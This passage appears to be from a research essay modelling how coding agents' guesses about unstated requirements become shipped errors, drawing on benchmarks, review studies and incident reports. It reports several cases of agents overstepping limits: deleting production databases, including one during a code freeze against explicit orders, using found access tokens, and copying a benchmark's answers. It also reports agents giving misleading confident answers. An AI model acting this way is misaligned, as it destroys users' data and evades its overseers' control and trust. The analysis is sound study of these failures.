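| a | Share of the remaining gaps that it asks about | 0.346 | Measured in a benchmark |
| q | Share of those questions that bring an answer the agent understands | 0.95 | Measured with a simulated client |
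| w | Chance that a guess is wrong | 0.5 | Assumed |
| d | Chance that review or testing catches a wrong guess | 0.5 | Assumed |

With these values, the agent settles 50 of the 100 gaps by searching. It asks about 17.3 of the other 50 and understands the answers to 16.4, which leaves 33.6 guesses. Half of the guesses (16.8) are wrong. Reviewers and tests catch half of those, so about 8.4 errors ship. The overturn rate would equal w if someone checked every guess, and the escape rate is 1 − d.

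Only a and q are based on measurements. The value of a is the recall of Claude Opus 4.6 on the software tasks that Trinh and colleagues built. If the agent asked about 55% of the gaps, as the later GPT-5.5 did, 6.0 errors would ship.

The value of q comes from the Upwork projects, where agents misunderstood 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements the client had fully stated. This range is close to a best case, because Li and colleagues' simulated client knew every requirement, and a real manager may not.

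Nobody has measured r, w or d for coding agents, but a few results suggest their rough size. Liu and colleagues judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful additions users made later from the project, though agents don't find everything they could. The students who modelled a requirements document misread 28% of its ambiguities, while HiL-Bench deliberately uses gaps that agents would almost always guess wrong. For ordinary work, w probably lies between these two rates. The only evidence for d comes from the failed Dutch project, where perhaps 4% to 17% of misreadings survived until acceptance testing, and that team could talk to its customer.

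The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their example values.

| Input | Low value | Errors shipped | High value | Errors shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.2 | 13.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| a | 0.1 | 11.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| q | 0.5 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| w | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 13.4 |
| d | 0.2 | 13.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Changing any one of r, w or d by ten percentage points changes the result by 1.7 errors, compared with 1.2 for a and 0.4 for q. Nobody has measured r, w or d, the three inputs that affect the result most. If all three take their unfavourable values, 34 errors ship. If all three take their favourable values, about half an error ships. The 8.4 figure therefore illustrates how the steps combine but is not reliable as a forecast.

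The answers have little effect here only because the agent asks so few questions. If it asked about 90% of the remaining gaps, lowering q from 0.95 to 0.5 would raise the number of errors shipped from 1.8 to 6.9.

### Why the chances don't simply multiply

The value of a comes from HiL-Bench, where the agent cannot fill gaps by searching or guessing. Using it with r = 0.5 and w = 0.5 assumes that the agent asks about ordinary gaps just as often. It may well ask less often when a gap has an obvious default, but its guess is then also more likely to be right.

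The number of errors that ship also depends on which gaps the agent asks about. In the example, 25 of the 50 remaining guesses would be wrong if the agent asked nothing. If its 16.4 useful answers all concern gaps it would have guessed wrong, 8.6 wrong guesses remain and 4.3 errors ship. If they all concern gaps it would have guessed correctly, all 25 wrong guesses remain and 12.5 errors ship. The averages are the same in both cases. An agent that forms a wrong belief and acts on it with confidence, as the GPT models in HiL-Bench tended to do, is closer to the second case.

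The most serious dependence is between w and d, because an agent often writes the tests for its own code. If it interprets "inactive" as "no login", its tests will use the same definition and won't increase d.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests written by a language model enforce faults in the code. They took 145 code changes from three scientific and data-analysis projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and added small faults that the projects' own tests didn't detect. A language model then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of its tests, depending on the project, enforced the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

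Even the small share of revealing tests is higher than it would be in ordinary use. Test generators of this kind normally keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests in order to count them.

Enforcing tests also do damage later, because they fail when somebody corrects the fault, and the developer then has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still enforced their fault. In the shop, the manager might explain a year later that "inactive" meant "no purchase", and when the next agent corrected the code, a failing test would appear to contradict her.

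The faults were artificial coding errors, such as a changed operator, rather than misread requirements. A model might detect some of these errors because the code looks odd, but a misread requirement leaves no such sign, so the results probably don't overstate the problem for specification errors.

Many tests that agents write check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of test code in agents' pull requests, found strong checks of the expected result in 25.6% of patches for bug fixes but only 18.2% of patches for new features, where most new requirements arrive.

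So a team has to base d on the share of wrong guesses it catches, which is probably lower than the share of ordinary bugs it catches.

### Which kinds of gap produce the most errors

The formula is more useful when applied to one kind of gap at a time, because the inputs differ so much from one kind to another. The values of r, w and d below are judgments, while a stays at 0.346 and q at 0.95 throughout.

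| Kind of gap | r | w | d | Errors shipped per 100 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules and exceptions | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 26.3 |
| Effects on other teams | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Reasons behind odd-looking code | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| Conventions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts visible in the code | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A business rule, such as finance's rule about closed accounts, often exists only in somebody's head. An agent that doesn't know of an exception will build the program without it, and a reviewer who doesn't know of it either will approve the result. Even when a rule is written down, an agent may not follow it. In 25 of the 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent replaced a documented rule with its own.

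Another team may depend on behaviour that the agent is about to change. If marketing counts customers every Monday from the same database table, the deletion program will change those counts. The agent can search its own code base for uses of the table, but the code for marketing's report may be somewhere else. Marketing's tests might catch the problem if somebody runs them before the release.

Another kind of gap is the missing reason for odd-looking code. For example, a line in the shop's program that waits two seconds before sending an email looks like a leftover, but someone may have added it because the mail service rejects faster requests. The Microsoft developers found the reason in only 28% of their searches, so r is 0.3 here. But an agent that leaves such a line alone is right by default, so w is lower than for business rules.

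Mistakes about conventions are easier to catch because the neighbouring code shows what the conventions are. A reviewer who has worked on the project for a year will spot a strange name or a misplaced file at once. Mistakes about facts visible in the code, such as whether the shop stores login dates, are even easier to catch because they tend to make the program or its tests fail.

Business rules stay first in the ranking unless w falls below about 0.38. The order of second and third place could easily change, because raising d for effects on other teams from 0.4 to 0.6 would produce a tie. Conventions would remain below all three even if the agent worked out only a tenth of them from the code.

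Using the same a and q for every kind probably makes the agent look better than it is on business rules, where the person it asks is least likely to know the answer. With q at 0.5, the figure rises from 26.3 to 32.4.

The table gives errors per 100 gaps of each kind, but a project doesn't contain equal numbers of each. If a task has 20 conventions to follow and one business rule to discover, the conventions will produce more errors on average (0.40, against 0.26 for the business rule). But most of the convention errors will be untidy names, and the business rule could be the reason the shop wanted the software.

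### The chances for the deletion ticket

For a single gap, the formula gives the probability that an error about it reaches production. These estimates are again judgments, and they assume an agent that gets the one-sentence ticket and can question only the manager who filed it.

| Gap | r | a | q | w | d | Chance that an error ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "inactive" means | 0 | 0.346 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% |
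| What "delete" means | 0.8 | 0.346 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Finance's rule on closed accounts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 76% |

That comes to about one specification error per ticket on average, and the finance rule accounts for three quarters of it. Its w is 1 because the agent leaves the exception out instead of choosing between two readings, so it is certain to be wrong. Asking more questions would help less than it might seem, because the manager may not know about the rule. Even if the agent asked about exceptions 90% of the time, a q of 0.5 would leave a 44% chance of shipping the error.

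The experiment closest to this ticket is *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of a code base or shortening how long a company keeps its logs. Each task comes in 32 wordings of varying clarity, while the files, tools and correct action stay the same. A script compares the system before and after to identify what the agent changed.

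When agents went ahead on the clearest wordings, which name the exact object, they acted on a wrong object in 9.6% of runs. The rate rose to 75.1% on the vaguest wordings, which use phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. These rates are the closest thing to a measurement of w for an agent that decides to go ahead, and they suggest that 0.5 is too low for a vague target. Vagueness about the intended *action* did much less harm, because an agent can often recover from it if the object is clear.

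The agents acted about as often when a mistake would have affected a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). They were also about equally likely to act on the wrong object in both cases. An agent like this won't ask more questions before an irreversible deletion than before a harmless one.

Ji and colleagues' findings also support ranking effects on other teams highly. Agents went beyond the necessary scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the task changed one self-contained thing, such as a build file or a ticket, and in 60% to 77% when it went through a mechanism that many services share, such as traffic routing or alerting.

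The models were small or are now old (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4), and they could run commands without approval. The widely quoted result that 56% to 68% of runs crossed a boundary excludes runs in which the agent stopped or asked. Including those runs lowers the range to 27% to 46%.

### What people catch before the merge

Developers correct many misreadings while the agent is still working. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for points where the developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of these, and in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left a significant gap in the request. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean loading more content as the user scrolls, when the developer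 wanted numbered pages.

Multiplied together, these figures imply that about 12% of the episodes arose because an agent guessed at something the requirements left out. In 38%, an agent broke an instruction the developer had explicitly stated. The formula excludes those errors because there was no gap to fill, but a team that wrote perfect tickets would still have to deal with them.

Tang and colleagues could count only the errors that developers noticed and complained about in the chat, so their data can't give a value for d. Rejected pull requests can't either, because they record only mistakes that somebody stopped.

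In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests by five agents on GitHub, 562 of which they could still access.

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Closed without any real human involvement | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed automated builds or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation, or wrong problem solved | 19 |
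| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Agent didn't follow or understand the reviewer | 9 |
| Task wrongly described | 7 |
| Other | 19 |

Counting every unwanted, incorrect, incomplete, misunderstood or misdescribed change as a specification error gives 74 of 562, or 13%. Excluding changes closed without human involvement raises the share to 22%. The true share is lower because the categories are broad. For example, one of the "unwanted features" was a change that a maintainer called too old and already superseded.

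Misread requirements are less prominent among these rejections than the ranking would suggest, but this is weak evidence against it because most rejections come with little explanation. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found no visible reason for 33% of 353 rejections. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that 68% of 654 rejections lacked clear feedback. Open-source projects are also a poor place to look for business rules, because a numerical library, for example, has no finance department to set them, and the maintainer who reviews a change often also decides what the software should do.

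The merged pull requests are more informative. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 of them and found that 79% were merged with no visible request for changes and no correction by a reviewer. In the 56 cases where reviewers did step in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings and project conventions, and less often with the software's behaviour. This fits a high d for conventions and a lower d for behaviour, but it would also fit agents that mostly got the behaviour right, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

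METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how much a careful reviewer adds to automated tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. Nearly all the patches had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have merged only about half as many of them as the test results implied, even after an adjustment for their own strictness. (They accepted just 68% of human patches that these projects had in fact merged years before.)

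Reviewers refused some patches over style and project standards, which again suggests that they readily see broken conventions. But they refused others because the patches broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, even though the tests had passed. Tests alone therefore give a d well below 1, even on tasks that SWE-bench's makers had screened for clear descriptions. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR points out that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

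### What happens after the merge

The best evidence from inside a company does not show developers undoing a lot of agents' work, as we would expect if agents shipped many specification errors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The share of pull requests that were *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly.

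He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature. The typical change also grew larger and the number of new features rose, so the added work wasn't trivial. These results are strong evidence against the idea that agents produce large amounts of obviously broken software at a company.

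Open-source data are consistent with this. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people, and 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent. The rates for three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, though the rate for another agent, OpenHands, was 34% higher than for people.

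The human rates in these two studies, 11.5% and 1.6%, differ by a factor of seven, so the result depends heavily on the counting method. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and looked for revert-like messages among later commits to it. That method misses rewrites whose commit messages don't mention a revert, and it could apparently count the reversal of some other change to the same file. Developers may also give agents smaller and better-specified jobs, in which case a low revert rate could come from a small n in the formula as easily as from good guesses.

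Reverts are also a poor measure of specification errors for more basic reasons. A developer reverts a change when it is plainly broken and removing it is the easiest remedy. If the deletion program lacks an exception for closed accounts, someone will add the exception in a new pull request, which may look like a new feature, rather than remove the whole program. If the program uses the wrong meaning of "inactive", the team may not find out for months, after a 90-day window has closed. By then the program may have erased customer data that a revert would not restore.

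The number of errors can also rise while their share falls or stays the same. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reverts per developer grew by about 40% while the number of pull requests grew by about 80%, after allowing for other influences, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests. If a team doubles its output and everything else in the formula stays the same, it ships twice as many specification errors, even though none of the percentages change.

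But code review changed too. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human review comment fell from 39% to 21%. If those commented reviews caught every wrong guess in the pull requests they covered, and nothing else caught any, d would be 0.21 and the example's 8.4 errors would become 13.3. That estimate is too pessimistic, because tests and automated reviewers catch some wrong guesses and colleagues also talk outside written reviews. But an automated reviewer has no more access to finance's unwritten rule than the agent does.

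Thinner review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with signs of AI use typically got a human review less often than others, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. Compared with pull requests in early 2024, reviewers in June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per line on pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% as many on others.

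*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the purpose of each later change that altered or removed a line. Developers changed agents' lines about as often as people's lines overall, but the rate of corrective changes was 46% higher for agents' lines. This method would capture most of the corrections that a revert count misses, including the added exception for closed accounts, as long as the developer described it as a fix.

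Xia and Miller can't say how many of the corrections fixed misread requirements rather than ordinary bugs. They did find that the extra maintenance on agents' code was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of a project's changes that were merged without review. This is a correlation, and a project that skips reviews may be careless in other ways, but it is what one would expect if reviewers catch some wrong guesses about requirements.

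These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because agents' changes may rarely be bad enough to discard but still need correcting more often than people's do. He and colleagues see their data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that reverts and quick fixes don't capture defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

### Incidents in production

In the best-known recent incident, in April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 acted on a guess and deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports, from the founder's account, that a single call to the cloud provider deleted both and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had reportedly been working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the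 system for testing. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

A summary marked as AI-generated in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. This explanation is only partly right. The instruction apparently didn't state the limits of the task, which is a specification gap, but the agent could probably have checked what the call would delete before making it. The missing information was therefore closest to a fact visible in the code, the kind of gap that comes last in the ranking.

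The ranking puts such gaps last partly because review and tests catch most wrong beliefs about facts. At PocketOS, the agent ran the command itself, so nobody reviewed it. If review and tests caught nothing (d = 0), errors about facts visible in the code would rise from 0.3 to 1.7 per 100 gaps. That rate is still low, but a single error was enough to cause the PocketOS incident. The ranking applies to code that somebody reviews and tests before it runs, and it doesn't measure how much harm each error does.

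In another famous deletion, an agent from Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. The project was under a code freeze, a ban on any changes, and the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make any. The deletion was not a specification error, because the instructions left no gap for the agent to fill. Preventing it would have required withholding access to the live database rather than writing better tickets or asking more questions.

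Collections of incidents give a wider view, but they don't measure how often errors occur. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 67 of them involving coding agents. In 25 of the 199, an agent acted on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount, and in another 27 it went beyond its task. Many of the others were attacks, and 89 of the 199 were demonstrations by researchers that harmed nobody. For this reason, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which lists 487 events, separates real losses from demonstrations. Among the 547 failures reported by users on GitHub and analysed in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), the most serious came from ordinary tasks, not misuse.

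These incidents confirm that agents act on wrong guesses about targets and limits, but they are weak evidence about business rules, the first kind of gap, because errors in those rules are harder to notice. Someone notices a missing database within minutes and can identify the command that deleted it. But a program that deletes the wrong customers' accounts every night can do so without an error message and still pass its tests. The shop would find out only when a subscriber couldn't log in or an auditor asked for a deleted account.

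## What written records can supply in place of a colleague

A coding agent can search a company's records at any hour without interrupting anyone, and each gap it fills that way is one it doesn't have to ask or guess about. But it can't find what nobody wrote down. In the most careful check of how much the records miss, two researchers reconstructed the histories of ten bugs at Microsoft and compared the records with what the people involved remembered.

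### What the records leave out

Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, picked nine recently closed bugs at random and added one that had come through customer support. They traced each bug backwards from its database entry to its discovery. They interviewed the last people who had done relevant work on the bug, then followed up the colleagues, emails and documents those people mentioned. They interviewed 26 people in all.

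Along the way they kept four versions of each history, each based on more evidence than the one before. Adding up their counts for the ten bugs gives these totals:

| Evidence | Events found | Share of the final total |
|---|---|---|
| The bug's database entry, analysed automatically | 103 | 17% |
| Emails and other databases as well, analysed automatically | 315 | 51% |
| The same records, read and connected by a person | 519 | 84% |
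| Interviews as well | 617 | 100% |

A person who read all the records could recover 84% of the events, which is encouraging for agents that can read and connect documents in a similar way. But a routine status change and the decision behind it count equally in that figure. In nine of the ten cases, the electronic records together still omitted important details. "Why" questions were probably the hardest to answer without interviews. For example, the researchers had to ask why a group had decided not to fix one bug, and why a tester had reported another that she suspected was a false alarm. In a third case, a developer submitted hundreds of new lines of code soon after somebody found the bug. He had copied them from the code of his old company, which Microsoft had bought, but anyone reading only the record would think he had written them very fast.

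The database entries were also wrong or misleading for seven of the ten bugs. A team had closed one bug as "Won't Fix" when the right label was "By Design". A developer using that entry to fill a gap in the specification could conclude that the behaviour was wrong but tolerable, when somebody had wanted it.

Aranda and Venolia then surveyed other Microsoft employees about the last bug each had helped to close, and 110 of 1,500 replied. In 35% of cases the entry's account of what people had done to fix the bug was missing, incomplete or inaccurate, and in 26% its account of the cause was. The listed owner had driven the work in only 34% of cases and had nothing to do with the bug in 11%. An agent that asked the listed owner would therefore often ask the wrong person.

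The study covered only ten bugs at one company, and people's memories contain errors too. It also excluded new features, because a trial case involved very different work. Companies now hold more conversations in chat and recorded calls, so more conversations probably leave a record. Aranda and Venolia expected that open-source projects might have less of a problem because they discuss most things in writing.

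Open-source developers write down many of their reasons, but in scattered places. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind 63 commits (recorded changes to the code) in five Java projects. The commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. The need for the change and the alternatives to it were more often in issue reports and pull requests. For example, a developer wrote in one commit message that OkHttp, a networking library, was dropping support for a connection feature called ALPN. A reader had to find a code comment and two issue reports to learn that the feature could crash programs on Android 4.4.

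Sun and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to collect such passages. It found 93% of the sentences that gave a goal, a need or an alternative, but only 51% of the sentences it picked out gave one. An agent can apparently gather nearly all the written reasons for a change, but it then has to separate them from about as much irrelevant text.

### Turning a gap into a search

To find out what "inactive" means in the deletion ticket, an agent first has to choose search terms. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* describes a 2025 system in which an agent writes a query based on a bug report, and a formula called BM25 ranks past commit messages by the words they share with the query. A search like this would find a commit about "inactive accounts" but could miss a finance memo about "dormant customers".

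Searching for synonyms won't find the finance rule, because the ticket doesn't hint at it. The agent would need a broader search, such as one for anything about keeping customer data. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents find files, counts a file as relevant if the agent needs it next, whether or not it resembles the request. In one type of task, the agent has to find the other files that a change affects.

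The agent also has to decide where to look, and each place can mislead it.

| Place | What the agent might find | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A program that removes inactive customers from the mailing list | It copies a definition meant for another purpose |
| Commit history | A change from immediate erasure to a 30-day delay | The message doesn't explain the delay |
| Tickets | An earlier request to delete old accounts, marked "Won't Fix" | It takes this for a rule, though the team only lacked time |
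| Design documents | A policy on customer data | The policy is older than the shop's subscriptions |
| Chat | The finance colleague's remark about closed accounts | The remark is in a private channel |

Agents miss answers even when they have access to the records that contain them. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) tested agents on a workspace with about 3,000 chat messages, 14 code repositories and nine shared documents. People and AI agents wrote the messages while working on real research projects, and people wrote or substantially rewrote about 70% of the messages. On 58 requests for specific information, the best agent, Muse Wonder in Meta's own harness, was right 81% of the time. Three researchers who could use AI tools averaged 91%.

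One common failure was stopping the search too early. An agent asked for the last meeting between two people might find a meeting in one channel, check the messages around it, and miss a later meeting in another channel. Similarly, an agent working for the shop could find a definition of "inactive" and miss the message that replaced it.

These scores suggest that even the best retrieval would fill only some of an agent's gaps. If the shop had written down half of the answers its agent needs, and the agent found and understood 81% of those, it would fill about 40% of its gaps from records.

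### Deciding which record counts

A relevant passage doesn't resolve a gap in the requirements if another passage contradicts it. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat et al., 2026) tested this on a fictional company with simulated sales, support, chat and document systems. When the rules for an answer were written down and the agents could run code, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly.

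The researchers then added eight questions that depend on a fact stated in neither the question nor any document. Twelve agents, each combining a model with a harness, tried every question three times. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, answered correctly in 18 of its 24 attempts. No agent using GPT-6 Astra got more than 13 right, and none using the other four models got more than six.

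Two of the eight questions required choosing between similar records. In one, a customer had signed one of several renewal offers, and only one offer was still valid on the day of signing. In the other, the company had two lists of planned work, and people had stopped updating one of them. The twelve agents were right in one of 72 attempts. The agents built on the two strongest models searched less on these questions than on the other six and never declined to answer. They presumably stopped searching once they found a plausible record.

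A third question involved two sales systems that gave different amounts for the same deal. A field in one system identified the other as the official source, and Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all six attempts. The other models gave one correct answer in 30. Labelling the official record takes little effort and evidently helps an agent that reads the label. But Gruenbaum and colleagues tested no people, and employees of a real company might also have struggled with the two unlabelled cases.

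Old records stay searchable in most companies, and *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) reproduces this by including outdated values in its 7,140 records. The newest record isn't always the right one. If a company has an approved policy from 2023 and a draft from 2025, the agent has to find out whether anyone approved the draft. Li and colleagues found that agents often mistake plans for finished work. For example, when asked about a section that a team had only proposed adding to a paper, an agent could invent the section's contents from nearby files.

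A single clear document also leaves some interpretation to the agent. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, gave eight models complete requirements documents for 43 tasks in established company software. The models averaged 75.0 on tasks where they had to infer less than a quarter of the conditions, and 56.8 where they had to infer more than half. The length of the document made little difference.

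### Reporting that nothing settles the matter

Sometimes the records contain no answer to a question. Li and colleagues included 48 such questions. Some asked for results that didn't exist, and others were based on false assumptions. To be correct, the agent had to decline to answer and give the right reason.

| | Finding information | Recognising that there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with AI tools | 91% | 90% |
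| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 75% |
| Muse Wonder | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 19% |

(Muse Wonder ran in Meta's harness, Gemini in Google's Antigravity, the Claude models in Claude Code, and the GPT models in Codex.)

The newer models are much better at this, but the model that searches best isn't the best at reporting that it found nothing. The GPT models often gave a definite answer first and mentioned the problem only at the end. One question asked whether the fix for an issue with one service had worked, when no such issue existed. GPT-6.1 Sol answered that it had worked, then added that the fix was for an issue with a different service. A person who reads the whole reply might notice the problem, but an agent that goes straight to writing code may act on the first sentence.

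Agents also made the opposite mistake. When Li and colleagues asked who on the team had been reluctant to take on work, some agents found no message with those words and declined to answer, although one person had repeatedly turned down tasks and missed deadlines.

If an agent searches for an exception to the shop's deletion rule and finds none, the shop may not have one, it may have one that nobody wrote down, or the exception may be in a folder the agent can't open. The manager needs to know which places the agent searched and which it couldn't open.

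Agents can do better when written records are easier to access. When Li and colleagues gave seven agents the chat history as ordinary files instead of through a search tool, the agents' overall scores rose by about eight points on average. The cost for Claude Opus 5.5 fell by 54%, but its score for finding information fell from 72% to 67%.

But a company can't give its agents access to everything, such as private messages or finance files that may contain salaries. Agents may also use access in ways nobody intended. While Li and colleagues were developing their test, a few agents used an access token to open the repository that held the answers and copied them. For closed records, somebody with permission has to look up the answer for the agent.

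### Instruction files

To save their agents from searching, many teams put general guidance in one file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every task. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

The largest test of files like AGENTS.md found no clear benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from older projects that had none. Files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by 2% on the 138 tasks and 0.5% on the 300. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could easily be chance. The generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files also made the agents take more steps.

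The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. Project overviews, which are common in these files, didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

A smaller experiment points the same way. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no file, a full instruction file, and a set of wiki pages that the agent could open when needed. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a file and 56% with either the file or the wiki, while Codex fell from 59% to 57% with the file and 53% with the wiki. With only 17 tasks, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect. In one project, where the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code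 ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and others in which instruction files made agents faster.

These results are weaker evidence about specification gaps than they look. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the 138 task descriptions to make them precise, which removed most of the gaps that a record could have filled. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had failed through faulty design or coding, which no fact in the file would have prevented. Nobody has run the more relevant test, which would give agents an incomplete ticket and a file containing the missing rule. Since agents generally follow specific instructions, a line such as "never delete closed accounts without asking finance" would probably help more than a description of the project's folders.

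### Histories of earlier work

Commit histories have given mixed results too. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) started with large agent-written changes that had broken existing tests. A model divided each change into small commits with explanatory messages, and a program used the failing tests to find the commit that had probably caused the fault. Other agents then tried to repair the code. The history helped four of six models (one model's success rate rose from 30.8% to 36.0%), made no difference to one, and slightly hurt another. With the history, five of the six also broke other tests more often. Identifying the faulty commit may explain much of the gain, since two similar histories that didn't identify it helped less.

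In one repair, an agent learned from a commit message why the code contained a certain call, the sort of explanation a developer would otherwise get from a colleague. It kept the call and fixed the fault by moving it. In an attempt without the commit history, it removed the call and broke three other tests.

In another case, the message wrongly described some deleted line breaks as "redundant", when deleting them had caused the fault. An agent repeatedly proposed restoring them, but kept going back to the message and doubting itself until it ran out of steps. A colleague who had made that mistake could have admitted it if the agent had asked.

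Agents can also keep notes on their own earlier tasks. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that store such notes, using Claude Code with a small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without notes, the best system raised the success rate from 35.3% to 42.6%. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved, notes that included unrelated work caused slightly more failures than they prevented. Chen and colleagues traced 115 failures to the notes. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program. It tended to follow notes without checking whether they still applied, as agents also do with outdated policies.

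### When to write the answer down

The most direct remedy for missing reasons is to write them down when the decision is made. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a decision record, a log in which each entry gives a decision, its background, the alternatives and the consequences. The paper argues plausibly that such a log preserves what code and tests can't show, but no published experiment appears to have measured the log's effect on an agent's success or costs.

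An agent can easily draft the entries, but it may invent a reason that sounds right, as the model did with the "redundant" line breaks. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes a focus group of architects in which some participants let AI write decision records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons.

Recording every reason also takes time, and nobody will ever need most of them. A team could instead wait until somebody asks and then record the answer. Suppose a team makes 100 decisions and people later ask about ten of them, three times each. If each question takes 20 minutes of people's time and each entry takes ten minutes to write, the policies compare like this:

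| Policy | Minutes spent writing | Minutes spent answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record nothing | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Record every reason at once | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Record an answer after the first question | 100 | 200 | 300 |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the time it takes to find and read an entry. Under them, recording everything takes the least time overall only if each entry takes less than about 2.2 minutes. A person checking an agent's draft might manage that, but the agent would then have 100 entries to search and keep up to date instead of ten.

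Recording an answer when somebody asks for it also preserves the asker's own words, so a later search is more likely to find the entry. The person who gave the answer can approve the text, which addresses the concern of the Microsoft developers who thought second-hand knowledge was not authoritative enough to put in the code.

Waiting to record a reason until someone asks about it fails if the only person who knows the reason leaves first, and it doesn't help with gaps that nobody notices. Reasons that only one or two people know, and where a mistake would have serious consequences, are therefore worth recording immediately. Finance's rule about closed accounts is one example. For the rest, waiting for the first question seems the better default, though nobody appears to have tested it.

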